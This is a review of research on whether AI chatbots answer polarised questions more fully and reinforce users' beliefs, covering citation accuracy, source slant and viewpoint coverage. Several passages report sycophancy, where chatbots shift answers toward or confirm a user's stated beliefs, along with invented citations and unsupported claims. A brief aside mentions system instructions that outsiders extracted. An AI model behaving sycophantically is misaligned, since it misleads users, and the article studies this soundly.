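# How chatbots answer questions on polarised topics, and whether they reinforce what users already believe

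## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer typed questions in ordinary language, and about half of American adults now use them. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 34% of US adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as making sense of lab results or deciding whether to see a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Far fewer adults, 8%, use chatbots for information about the 2026 midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

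Polarised topics are those on which the public holds strong and opposed views, whether or not experts disagree. Vaccination, climate change and immigration are the usual examples. Researchers have made two claims about how chatbots handle these topics. The comprehensiveness claim is that chatbots answer questions on polarised topics more fully than questions on neutral ones. The reinforcement claim is that chatbots confirm what the user already believes.

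Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) claim in *Users’ Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT’s Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* that ChatGPT's answers on controversial issues are often more comprehensive, and that they may reinforce users' confirmation biases. They cite one earlier study for each claim, but neither study quite establishes the claim it is cited for. For comprehensiveness, they cite *DELPHI* (2023), in which Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues put only controversial questions to the models and so had no answers to neutral questions for comparison. For reinforcement, they cite *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), in which Sharma, Liao and Xiao found that people asked more one-sided questions of a chatbot-style search tool than of a web search engine, but found no significant difference in how far people's stated attitudes moved.

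The claims also need different tests. Researchers can test the comprehensiveness claim by collecting and reading chatbots' answers, but testing the reinforcement claim means asking people what they believe before and after they read an answer. Evidence for one claim does little to support or refute the other, because a thorough answer may leave every reader's views unchanged and a thin one may harden them.

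### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After this first round of training, the model can continue almost any text in the same manner, including a one-sided text. Sharma and colleagues saw a risk that a system designed to produce the expected continuation may favour information the user already agrees with, more than older search algorithms do. They also thought a chatbot might do the opposite, because by summarising many documents it can show people views they would never have clicked on.

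The company then trains the model further. People rate or compare sample answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Much of a chatbot's manner, including its tidy headings and polite caution, comes from this stage. The stage is also one possible source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to move its answer towards the user's stated or inferred views. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement.

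Written rules shape the answer too. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe it as a guide to how models should behave on matters such as sensitive topics, honesty and style. Models can fail to follow it, so they built tests to measure how well models do. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Many of the rules are only defaults, which developers and users can override. One principle is that the model should avoid steering users with an agenda. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants models to follow this chain of command because, if a model chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging what is moral.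 Because developers can give the same model different instructions, two products that run on it can answer the same question on immigration differently.

Sometimes the chatbot also searches for sources. In the system that Sharma and colleagues built for their experiments, the software looks for passages whose meaning resembles the user's question. It gives the model those passages along with the conversation so far, and the model uses the passages to write its answer. The user's wording therefore affects both the choice of passages and the text the model continues. A belief mentioned in the user's opening message remains available to the model several messages later.

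In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified the users' side of 4.30 million public chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most of the political exchanges were practical requests for information, a draft letter or help with an official document, and only a small minority contained an explicit opinion. The users had agreed to release their conversations or had shared them by link, so the figures do not describe chatbot users in general. They suggest that a chatbot often has little evidence of a user's beliefs beyond the wording of the request.

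### Contested, settled and neutral questions

How many immigrants a country should admit each year is a contested question, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree on the number if they weigh wages, humanitarian duty and social cohesion differently. Whether human activity is warming the climate is a settled question, because the evidence supports one answer, even though part of the public disputes it. Highway infrastructure is a neutral topic, meaning one that provokes little public disagreement. When Xue and colleagues asked participants to rate how controversial six topics were on a five-point scale, immigration scored highest (4.36) and highway infrastructure lowest (1.96).

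These labels fit questions better than topics. Climate change is a polarised topic, but it includes the settled question of what causes the warming, the contested question of how fast to cut emissions, and many questions that nobody argues about, such as how a thermometer station works. Sun and colleagues therefore sorted questions instead of topics. Their annotators judged how likely each question was to provoke strong emotion and how likely people were to hold opposing opinions on it. The question of whether God exists scores high on both, so it counts as controversial. Which breed of dog is the most cheerful scores high only on disagreement, whether it is ever acceptable to harm someone for no reason scores high only on emotion, and whether the Earth is flat scores low on both.

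However, both ratings concern the public's reactions, not the evidence, so human-caused warming can fall into the same category as the existence of God. The ratings also depend on who gives them. The annotators were native English speakers who had spent much of their lives in an English-speaking country in Western Europe, and they were told to judge for the "Western world". Even so, they agreed only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, was about 0.35.

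The experiment by Xue and colleagues has a similar problem. Its controversial topics were COVID-19 vaccines, climate change and immigration. Many questions about vaccines and climate have settled answers, but many about immigration do not. An average over all three topics cannot show whether ChatGPT handles contested questions differently from settled ones, and that difference matters a good deal in judging its answers.

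### Comprehensive, balanced and accurate answers

A comprehensive answer covers the main considerations and viewpoints. A balanced answer treats competing positions with comparable care and quality. An accurate answer states what is true. An answer with one of these qualities may lack the others.

Suppose someone asks whether their country should admit more immigrants, and the chatbot gives five points on each side, on topics from labour shortages to housing. It supports each point in favour with a statistic, but begins each point against with "some people worry that". This phrase is an example of hedging, wording that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim. The answer is comprehensive because it leaves out nothing important, but it is not balanced because it hedges only one side. A researcher who only counted viewpoints would miss this imbalance.

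Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether human activity is warming the climate. The chatbot gives one paragraph to the findings of climate scientists and another, equally long and polished, to the idea that the sun is responsible. Both positions get equal care, so the answer is balanced in the sense above, but it is badly misleading. Presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one is called false balance. A good answer to a settled question will usually give more weight to the side the evidence supports.

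An answer can also be accurate but one-sided. A fact-checker would find no error in three true sentences about the drawbacks of immigration, even though they omit its benefits.

Sun and colleagues call an answer comprehensive if it includes diverse and opposing views, but their definition doesn't require it to treat those views equally well. Xue and colleagues counted external links as a sign of an answer's factual basis, and headings, bullet points and similar formatting as a sign of its clarity. They also scored the complexity of its language as a matter of style, but they did not measure comprehensiveness. None of their measures can stand in for coverage or balance, because additional links may all support the same side, and a long answer with many headings can still leave out the strongest objection.

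### Confirmation bias, selective exposure and echo chambers

Sharma and colleagues take their definitions from psychology. Selective exposure is a systematic preference for information that agrees with one's existing view over information that conflicts with it. Confirmation bias means seeking out information that supports one's view or giving it more weight. Psychologists attribute both to a wish to avoid cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas. An echo chamber is an environment where only information supporting one outlook circulates.

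All of these can occur in a single conversation. For example, a supporter of sanctuary cities (US cities that limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement) might ask a chatbot about the benefits of giving such cities federal funding. By asking only about benefits, she engages in selective exposure before the chatbot answers. The chatbot may respond with an accurate list of benefits, since she asked for one. If it adds a paragraph on the drawbacks, she may show confirmation bias by skimming it or by finding its arguments weaker than she would if they supported her side. If she then builds each new question on the part of the last answer she liked, and the chatbot keeps going along with her, the conversation becomes a small echo chamber in which she is the only human. But it is still only part of what she reads and hears, and friends or newspapers may offer opposing views.

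The vocabulary causes some confusion, because a few researchers apply "confirmation bias" to the machine. *Confirming Our Biases?* (*Confirming Our Biases?*, 2026)

 gives the name "confirmation bias effect" to a model's tendency to produce statements that fit the belief in the prompt. One of its test prompts tells the model that the user personally believes gravity does not make objects fall towards Earth, and then asks whether a statement that agrees or disagrees with this may be true. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) likewise speaks of a computational form of the bias, in which a chatbot confirms the user's premise instead of questioning it. The danger, on this argument, is greatest when someone asks a medical or legal question that already presumes a particular course of action.

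Sycophancy is the clearer word for what both works describe, because confirmation bias, as psychologists use the term, is a tendency in people. A company could train all the sycophancy out of a model without changing its users' confirmation bias.

### Measuring reinforcement

Reinforcement is a change in belief further in the direction the person already leaned. Persuasion is a change towards the position the chatbot presents, whatever the person believed before. Telling them apart requires two ratings from the same person on the same scale, and a sign for the side on which that person began:

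reinforcement = s × (belief after − belief before)

Here s is +1 if the person began above the midpoint of the scale and −1 if they began below it. Sharma and colleagues use this measure and call it "confirmatory attitude change". Their six-point scale had no middle option, so every participant had to take a side. On a scale from 1 to 7, s is undefined for someone who starts at the midpoint of 4, so researchers have to leave such people out or report them separately.

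Consider two people who rate their support for a policy from 1 to 7, before and after talking to a chatbot.

| | Before | After | Change in belief | s | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 6 | 6.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Opponent | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 | | 0 |

Average belief rises by 0.5 while average reinforcement is zero. The supporter has become more convinced of their view and the opponent less convinced of theirs, so both have been persuaded in the same direction. If the opponent had moved from 2 to 1.5 instead, average belief would not have changed, and average reinforcement would have been 0.5. A study that reported only average belief would not show that the two had moved apart.

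Average reinforcement can be misleading when one side outnumbers the other. Suppose 80 people start at 6 and 20 start at 2, and a chatbot moves everyone up by 0.5. Average reinforcement is (80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5) / 100, or 0.3, even though the chatbot moved everyone in the same direction. Reporting the two groups separately makes this clear, because the supporters score +0.5 and the opponents −0.5.

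Extreme ratings are a further difficulty because a person who starts at 7 has no room to move up. Ratings also vary by chance. Someone who ticks 7 once is fairly likely to tick 6 the next time, and the formula records this as negative reinforcement even if nothing has changed the person's mind. A comparison group that gives both ratings without using the chatbot shows how much of this drift to expect.

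Not every experiment allows this calculation. Xue and colleagues asked one question per issue on a four-point scale beforehand and four questions on a five-point scale afterwards, so the difference between the two scores would mean little. They acknowledge that they did not measure attitude change directly.

A positive reinforcement score can also be a good result, because the reinforced belief may be true. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes trials in which people researched political issues with a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated their belief in true and false claims before and after, and the paper reports the results on a scale from 1 to 7. A move from 6 to 6.5 gets the same reinforcement score whether the claim is true or false, but the participant is better informed only if it is true.

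## How answers on controversial and neutral topics differ in references, structure and length

Testing the comprehensiveness claim requires answers from the same chatbot on both polarised and neutral topics. Xue and colleagues collected such answers, though to study style more than coverage. In November 2024 they recruited a nationally representative sample of 937 US adults and randomly assigned each person one of six topics. The controversial topics were COVID-19 boosters, climate change and immigration, and the neutral ones were artificial sweeteners, microplastics and highway reconstruction. The neutral topics were only relatively neutral, with participants rating them 2.29 out of 5 for controversy on average, compared with 3.78 for the controversial ones.

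Each participant read a short scenario in which their neighbours were discussing the topic, and then had to gather information from GPT-4o, at that time the main model behind ChatGPT, so that they could join in. They had to exchange at least five messages with it and submit a link to the conversation. Of the 937 participants, 137 gave links that did not work and 53 had talked about something else, which left 747 usable conversations.

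### Links, structure and complexity

Xue and colleagues measured references by counting the external links in each answer and averaging them over the conversation. They did not count sources that ChatGPT named without linking to them. They measured structure by adding up headings, bullet points, numbered points and pieces of bold text. An average answer had about 22 of these elements, nearly half of them bold text, so the measure reflects emphasis as much as organisation.

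"Cognitive complexity", a less obvious measure, comes from an index that the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues developed in a study of college admissions essays. The index uses only function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "they". Articles and prepositions raise the score, while pronouns, auxiliary verbs, negations and a few other classes lower it. "The effect of immigration on the wages of workers in construction" therefore scores higher than "they say it could hurt them, but it doesn't always". The index measures how dense and noun-heavy the style is, not how many considerations an answer covers.

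A separate language model scored each text from 0 to 1 for action-oriented language, meaning suggestions and recommendations. The table gives the average for each measure, followed by the estimated difference between controversial and neutral topics.

| Feature of ChatGPT's answers | Average (standard deviation) | Controversial minus neutral (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| External links per answer | 0.62 (1.66) | +1.05 (0.11) |
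| Structural elements per answer | 21.89 (14.23) | −5.84 (0.70) |
| Cognitive complexity | 0.59 (0.10) | +0.06 (0.01) |
| Action-oriented language | 0.14 (0.34) | +0.08 (0.02) |

All four differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). They come from regressions that hold constant the issue area (health, science or policy), the participant's earlier attitude, the style of the participant's messages, and the number of words on each side of the conversation.

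The difference in links is large compared with the average. If the two groups were about equal in size, ChatGPT gave roughly one link per answer on controversial topics and one per ten answers on neutral ones. A minority of conversations probably contained most of the links, because the standard deviation is more than twice the mean.

Answers to the controversial tasks may have contained more links because the tasks were more topical, not because they were controversial. The booster task began with a summer surge in COVID-19 cases and a newly released booster. The climate task asked participants to find out why July 2024 had been the hottest month on record, and the immigration task mentioned the approaching presidential election. None of the neutral tasks mentioned a recent event. A model that has to look up something recent will usually link to what it finds.

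The number of available sources could also matter, since far more people write about vaccines than about highway reconstruction. Policy topics drew 0.57 fewer links per answer than science topics. That is about half the difference Xue and colleagues attribute to controversy, so the subject seems to have some effect of its own. With only three topics on each side, they cannot separate these explanations. A better test would include old questions on polarised topics, such as how vaccines produce immunity, and new questions on neutral ones, such as what a recent highway bill will pay for.

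More searching might explain both the extra links and the lower structure count, if GPT-4o used fewer headings and bullet points when it wrote from search results. The experiment doesn't test this, and it covers essentially one model, which OpenAI has since replaced.

### How readers reacted to complex answers

Participants rated the more complex answers lower on quality, likability and intelligence, but not significantly lower on trustworthiness. Yet participants who received more complex answers reported more favourable attitudes to the issue afterwards, even after Xue and colleagues adjusted for their earlier attitudes. The researchers suggest that people dislike difficult text but process it more carefully.

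These effects are small. When an answer was one standard deviation more complex than average, participants rated its quality about 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale, and their attitudes were about 0.07 points more favourable on a five-point scale. The researchers did not assign people to simple or complex answers. Participants whose own messages scored higher for complexity tended to get more complex replies, and the analysis of attitudes did not adjust for how people wrote. The result may therefore partly reflect differences between participants.

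"Favourable" also means more support on some topics (vaccines, immigration, highway reconstruction and artificial sweeteners) but more concern on others (climate change and microplastics). An average shift of this kind looks more like persuasion than reinforcement, because Xue and colleagues did not measure it relative to the side each person started on. The number of links in the answers had no detectable relation to attitudes.

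### Evidence on length

Xue and colleagues controlled for word count, so their results in effect compare answers of equal length. They show that ChatGPT gave more links and used fewer structural elements on controversial topics, but not whether those answers were longer.

There is little direct evidence on how chatbots' answers differ between controversial and neutral topics. In *ChatGPT and Bard Responses to Polarizing Questions*, Goyal, Siddique and colleagues (2023) asked both chatbots 200 questions from Quora on each of 12 polarising topics. ChatGPT's answers averaged 195 words, and those of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, averaged 229. The researchers asked no neutral questions, so there is no baseline for judging whether either chatbot wrote more than usual.

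*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) comes closer by comparing the length of models' answers about political figures in general with the length of their answers about a more contentious group. This group consists of figures whom at least 80% of the models identified as having been accused of something, such as a crime or a human rights violation. Every model's answers were slightly longer for the contentious group. But both groups consist of political figures, so the comparison does not include a neutral topic. An accusation also gives a model more to report, which could lengthen an answer even if the model doesn't treat controversy differently.

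The choice of product can greatly change the length of an answer. In *DeepTRACE*, an audit from August 2025, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues split answers into separate statements and counted them. For the same questions, GPT-5 averaged 35 statements with ordinary web search and 142 in its deep research mode, in which the model searches in many steps and writes a long report.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 1,534 comparisons in which users chose between two AI search answers that both cited news. Users tended to prefer the longer answer, while the political leaning and quality of the news sources made no significant difference. A long answer may therefore seem thorough even when it leaves things out.

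### How a chatbot comes to cite a source

When a chatbot answers from what it learned in training, it often gives no links. Most links come from web searches that the model itself starts. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines these searches in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Searching has become more common on all four platforms, but ChatGPT searched in only about 6% of exchanges over the whole period.

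Models differ greatly in how often they search. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through the companies' programming interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched when answering 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash 584, Grok-4.3 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 825. The number of links in one chatbot's answers is therefore a poor guide to the number in another's, and the 2024 result from GPT-4o may not hold for current products.

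Part of the difference comes from the instructions a company gives its model, but more comes from the model's own tendencies. Amani and colleagues tested this with versions of OpenAI's instructions that outsiders had extracted and published. OpenAI's o4-mini searches often, but its searches fell from 634 to 478 when it was given the more restrained instructions for GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat's searches rose only from 140 to 169 with o4-mini's instructions.

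The extracted instructions for GPT-5.3-chat tell it to search when information may have changed, when a topic is obscure, when a mistake on a medical, legal or financial matter could do harm, and when the user asks for sources. They don't list controversy as a reason to search. The instructions for o4-mini do mention politics, but as a subject on which information quickly goes out of date. This fits the idea that the extra links in the experiment by Xue and colleagues came from a need for recent information, although GPT-4o may have had different instructions in 2024. Under these rules, a question about the latest immigration figures would trigger a search, but an equally controversial question about whether nations have a right to close their borders might not.

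When a model searches, it writes its own queries. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT sent about three queries per prompt and got back about 43 pages, while Claude sent about two and got back 17. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sites in the results on ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, but not on Claude. DeepSeek cited 34% of the pages its searches returned, ChatGPT 13% and Grok less than 2%.

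Users of AI search see fewer sources than users of an ordinary search engine, and often different ones. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through six AI search tools and through Google and Bing. The AI tools cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on the first page of ordinary search results. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers and Gemini none in 38%. Of all the sites that appeared, 37% came up only in the AI tools. Only 2,281 of the queries, about 4%, were controversial questions, so the averages mostly describe other subjects.

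### Whether the sources support the answer

Amani and colleagues broke answers into individual claims and had language models check each one against the pages that the chatbot had retrieved. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30 to 46% of cases, depending on the platform. Pages cited elsewhere in the answer, or retrieved but never cited, supported other claims. At least 15 to 20% of claims had no support in any of these pages. About 1 to 2% of citations used invented web addresses.

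The unsupported claims were also less accurate. On ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84 on a five-point scale of factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, it scored 3.50 for accuracy with search and 2.81 when Amani and colleagues switched search off. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly worse with search, at 3.29 compared with 3.41 without it. These figures cover everyday prompts of all kinds, not polarised topics in particular.

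The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues addresses controversy more directly. Its 303 questions include 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments for and against contentious proposals. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the other 135. The researchers asked nine AI search and deep research systems every question, and a language model judged whether each listed source supported each statement in the answer. In the table, a relevant statement counts as unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that lead to a page supporting the statement beside them.

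| System | Sources listed | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5, web search | 13.5 | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% |
| YouChat, deep research | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
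| Gemini, deep research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |

Answers that listed more sources were not always better supported. YouChat listed by far the most sources, but its answers never cited two thirds of them, and three quarters of its relevant statements were not supported by any listed source. GPT-5's deep research mode did much better with a third as many sources.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. When people repeated 100 of the language model's checks on whether a source supported a statement, their judgements correlated with the model's at only 0.62. The software could not open about 15% of the web pages, so statements that relied on those pages may have been counted as unsupported. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in their table but 40.3% in their text. Their rates of unsupported statements are mostly much higher than those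 of Amani and colleagues, who tested different products and also gave credit for pages that a chatbot had retrieved but not cited.

An answer counted as one-sided if it lacked either a statement in favour or a statement against. This is a crude test of coverage, because a single sentence for the other side is enough to pass it. Some debate questions were also leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and an answer that gives only the reasons requested is one-sided by definition. Even so, the results cast doubt on the idea that chatbots are especially comprehensive on controversial topics. Among the three ordinary AI search engines whose scores the researchers compared, Perplexity wrote the longest answers, at about 19 statements each, and more than 83% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided.

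Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculated their source and citation measures over all 303 questions together, not separately for debate and expert questions. Their results show that references are often unreliable, but not whether they are better or worse on controversial subjects. Separate results could have provided a comparison much like the one needed for the comprehensiveness claim.

### The political leaning of cited outlets

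On polarised topics, readers may care who published a source as well as whether it supports the claim. Yang examined more than 366,000 citations by OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models from March to May 2025, and about 9% were to news outlets. The outlets' political leaning scores were based on the party registration of the Twitter users who shared their stories, so an outlet shared mainly by Democrats counts as left-leaning.

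Left-leaning outlets received 14.5% of OpenAI's news citations, 23.6% of Perplexity's and 26.3% of Google's. Right-leaning outlets received about 1% or less from each. Nearly all the rest went to outlets in the centre, which on this scale include the New York Times and CNN. Two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press, received 35% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. About 90% or more of each provider's news citations went to outlets with high quality ratings. If fewer right-leaning outlets have such ratings, a preference for quality could explain some of the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

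Yang found no significant relation between a question's topic and the share of left-leaning citations, despite expecting political questions to draw more partisan sources. This was a weak test because most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment.

A little more evidence comes from a case study in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which used articles that chatbots had cited in September 2026 when answering five questions about the US midterm elections. For three of the five questions, the chatbots had cited too few right-leaning articles to make up a balanced set.

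Both AI search tools and conventional search engines show a political tilt, which varies between products. Zhang and colleagues found that AI search tools were no more politically neutral than Google and Bing. Gemini often cited far-left sites, and Grok scored lowest for partisan neutrality.

The search engine behind a chatbot can reverse the political slant of the sources it cites, so a slant need not come from the language model. Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, ran about 80 US queries through GPT-4o in three set-ups. In ChatGPT's own interface, 55% of the retrieved articles came from left-leaning sources and 6% from right-leaning ones, with the rest unlabelled. The figures were 72% and 22% with NewsAPI, a news search service, and 35% and 57% with Bing.

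*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) also reports an exception to the usual pattern, in Iceland. When a public AI service there searched the web, 57% of the references that the researchers could match to a national media survey were to outlets with right-leaning audiences. In 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, the state-funded broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Like Yang's scores, the survey describes an outlet's audience, and an outlet with a right-leaning audience can still publish a neutral article.

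## Whether the answers cover opposing views fairly

The claim that chatbots answer controversial questions more comprehensively goes back to DELPHI, a dataset that Sun and colleagues built at Apple in 2023. They started with nearly half a million questions from the question-and-answer website Quora. More than 90% of these looked uncontroversial, so they used GPT-3.5 to estimate how controversial each question was and drew most of their sample from those with high estimates. Human annotators then rated 29,201 questions for strong emotion and opposing opinions. The 2,281 questions that averaged at least 4 on both ratings counted as controversial.

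Sun and colleagues put controversial questions to five language models and used a model to judge whether each answer contained diverse and opposing views. The comprehensiveness rate is the share of answers judged to contain such views. They also calculated an acknowledgement rate, the share of answers that began with "As an AI language model", which they took as a sign that the model was acknowledging the controversy.

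| Model | Comprehensiveness rate | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 17.01% | 0% |
| Falcon-7B | 33.32% | 25.9% |
| Falcon-40B | 58.92% | 42.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.49% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 98.99% | 46.8% |

By this measure, the best models of 2023 nearly always mentioned more than one side of a controversial question. But the figures don't include answers to neutral questions, so they can't show whether the models were more comprehensive on controversial ones. Sun and colleagues could have made this comparison, since nearly 27,000 of the questions they annotated were not classed as controversial.

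There is some reason to expect high rates on any open-ended question. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) found that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant leads to longer answers, each combining information that the raw model would have spread over several attempts. GPT-4 might therefore have been almost as thorough on an uncontroversial question, such as how to choose a bicycle.

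The grading is another weakness. The DELPHI paper names GPT-3.5 as the grader in its description of the method but GPT-4 in its results. Either way, one of the two top-scoring models graded its own answers. Language models also overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text and misclassify concessions, according to *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of how well they recognise different perspectives. A grader that made these mistakes might count "although some people object, the policy works" as a fair account of two positions.

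The test checked only whether opposing views were present, so even a perfect grader would have passed some poor answers. The DeepTRACE audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a similarly lenient standard but still classed more than half of GPT-5's answers to debate questions as one-sided. A 99% rate for one model on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence about other models and questions.

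The acknowledgement rate is even harder to interpret. GPT-4 used the stock phrase about half as often as GPT-3.5, although more of its answers included opposing views. The rate may simply reflect which models had learned ChatGPT's phrasing. The two Falcon models were trained on ChatGPT conversations, while Dolly, which was trained on no OpenAI output, never opened with the phrase.

### Counting the viewpoints in an answer

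A stricter test starts with a list of viewpoints and checks how many of them an answer represents. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, apply this idea to the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable. For each question, they calculate:

coverage = viewpoints the answer represents / viewpoints in the window

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, and the highest possible score is 1.

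To avoid choosing the viewpoints themselves, the researchers surveyed about 1,200 Americans who resembled the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions in their own words and voted on statements that other participants had written. Software then grouped people who tended to vote alike, and each group stood for one viewpoint. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer from eight models represented their perspective. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the group that held it rated the answer at least 4 on average.

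On gun control, for example, the survey found six viewpoints. Seven of the eight models covered none of them. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two, for a score of 2/6, or 0.33. About 66% of the participants held one of those two views, so o4-mini scored 0.66 on a second version of the measure, which weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it.

Across all 60 questions, the eight models' unweighted scores, adjusted for question difficulty, ranged from 0.350 to 0.417. Even a pooled score, which counted every viewpoint that at least one model covered, was only 0.69.

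Fifteen of the questions concerned political disputes, such as tariffs, policing and mass deportation. The other 45 came from a collection about religion, work, family and personal values. All eight models scored lower on the political questions, averaging 0.28 compared with 0.43 on the others. The political questions had more viewpoints to cover (9.6 on average, compared with 7.1), but across all 60 questions the number of viewpoints was only weakly related to coverage. These results are some evidence against the claim that chatbots become more comprehensive as a subject becomes more polarised, though they don't test it directly because the other 45 questions were not on neutral topics.

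Participants judged whether the whole answer represented them, so someone with firm views may give less than a 4 to an answer that argues their side well and the opposing side just as well. Low scores on political questions could therefore partly reflect stricter raters.

Two answers that cover the same number of viewpoints can also represent very different numbers of people. The question about mass deportation produced 11 viewpoints, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four. About 77% of participants held one of the four viewpoints GPT-4.1 covered, compared with 7% for Llama 4 Maverick.

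Surveys of this kind are slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict the participants' ratings. On the political questions, the predictions usually ranked a model about where people had ranked it, but they put Claude 3.7 Sonnet second when people had put it seventh. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* uses another automated method, which splits people's written responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief, so scores from neutral prompts may overstate coverage for users who say what they think.

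### An example in which coverage and balance diverge

Suppose a survey finds five viewpoints on whether a country should admit more immigrants. Two groups want more, one to fill jobs and the other to protect refugees. Two want fewer, one because housing is short and the other because towns need time to adjust. The fifth group would keep the total as it is but select more people for their skills. A chatbot gives this answer:

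> Immigrants do jobs on farms and in care homes that employers struggle to fill. Admitting refugees saves lives. Some people worry about housing, or feel that their towns are changing too fast. Others would admit the same number of people but choose more of them for their skills.

All five viewpoints appear, so coverage is 5/5, or 1, if a mention is enough. For balance, an argument gets one point if the answer states it plainly and half a point if the answer presents it only as a worry or a feeling. The balance score is the lower side's total divided by the higher side's. The case for more immigration gets two points and the case for less gets one, so balance is 0.5.

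Now take a shorter answer:

> Immigrants do jobs on farms and in care homes that employers struggle to fill. New arrivals also need homes, which pushes up rents where housing is scarce.

| | Coverage | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second answer | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The first answer covers more positions than the second but is less balanced. It is the better choice for someone who wants to know what positions exist, but it could make a reader who knows little about the subject think that only one side has real arguments.

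The scoring rule for balance is rough, and it treats strong and weak arguments alike. The coverage score also depends on who decides whether a viewpoint is present. If the two groups who want less immigration thought the words "worry" and "feel" did not represent them, the first answer's coverage would be 3/5, or 0.6, in a survey like that of Poole-Dayan and colleagues.

Real models show a similar conflict. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest OvertonScore, but Americans in a separate survey rated its answers the second most politically slanted of the models tested. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a moderate negative correlation (−0.41) between perceived neutrality and coverage. Only seven models appeared in both studies, so the evidence for a general trade-off is weak.

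### The companies' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a test that varies the political slant of the request. Each company ran its test on its own models and used one of those models as the main grader.

Anthropic's test gives the model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. A grader compares the two responses for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If the model defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points, it gets a low score for even-handedness. The test also measures how often responses acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses.

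Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Scores for acknowledging opposing perspectives were much lower. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 35%, Grok 4 at 34% and Llama 4 at 31%.

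The gap between the two measures matters because a user normally sees only one of the two answers in a pair. A model can get full marks for even-handedness by writing equally good essays for both sides, even if neither essay mentions the opposing view. This is not necessarily a fault, because many of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay or a one-sided argument.

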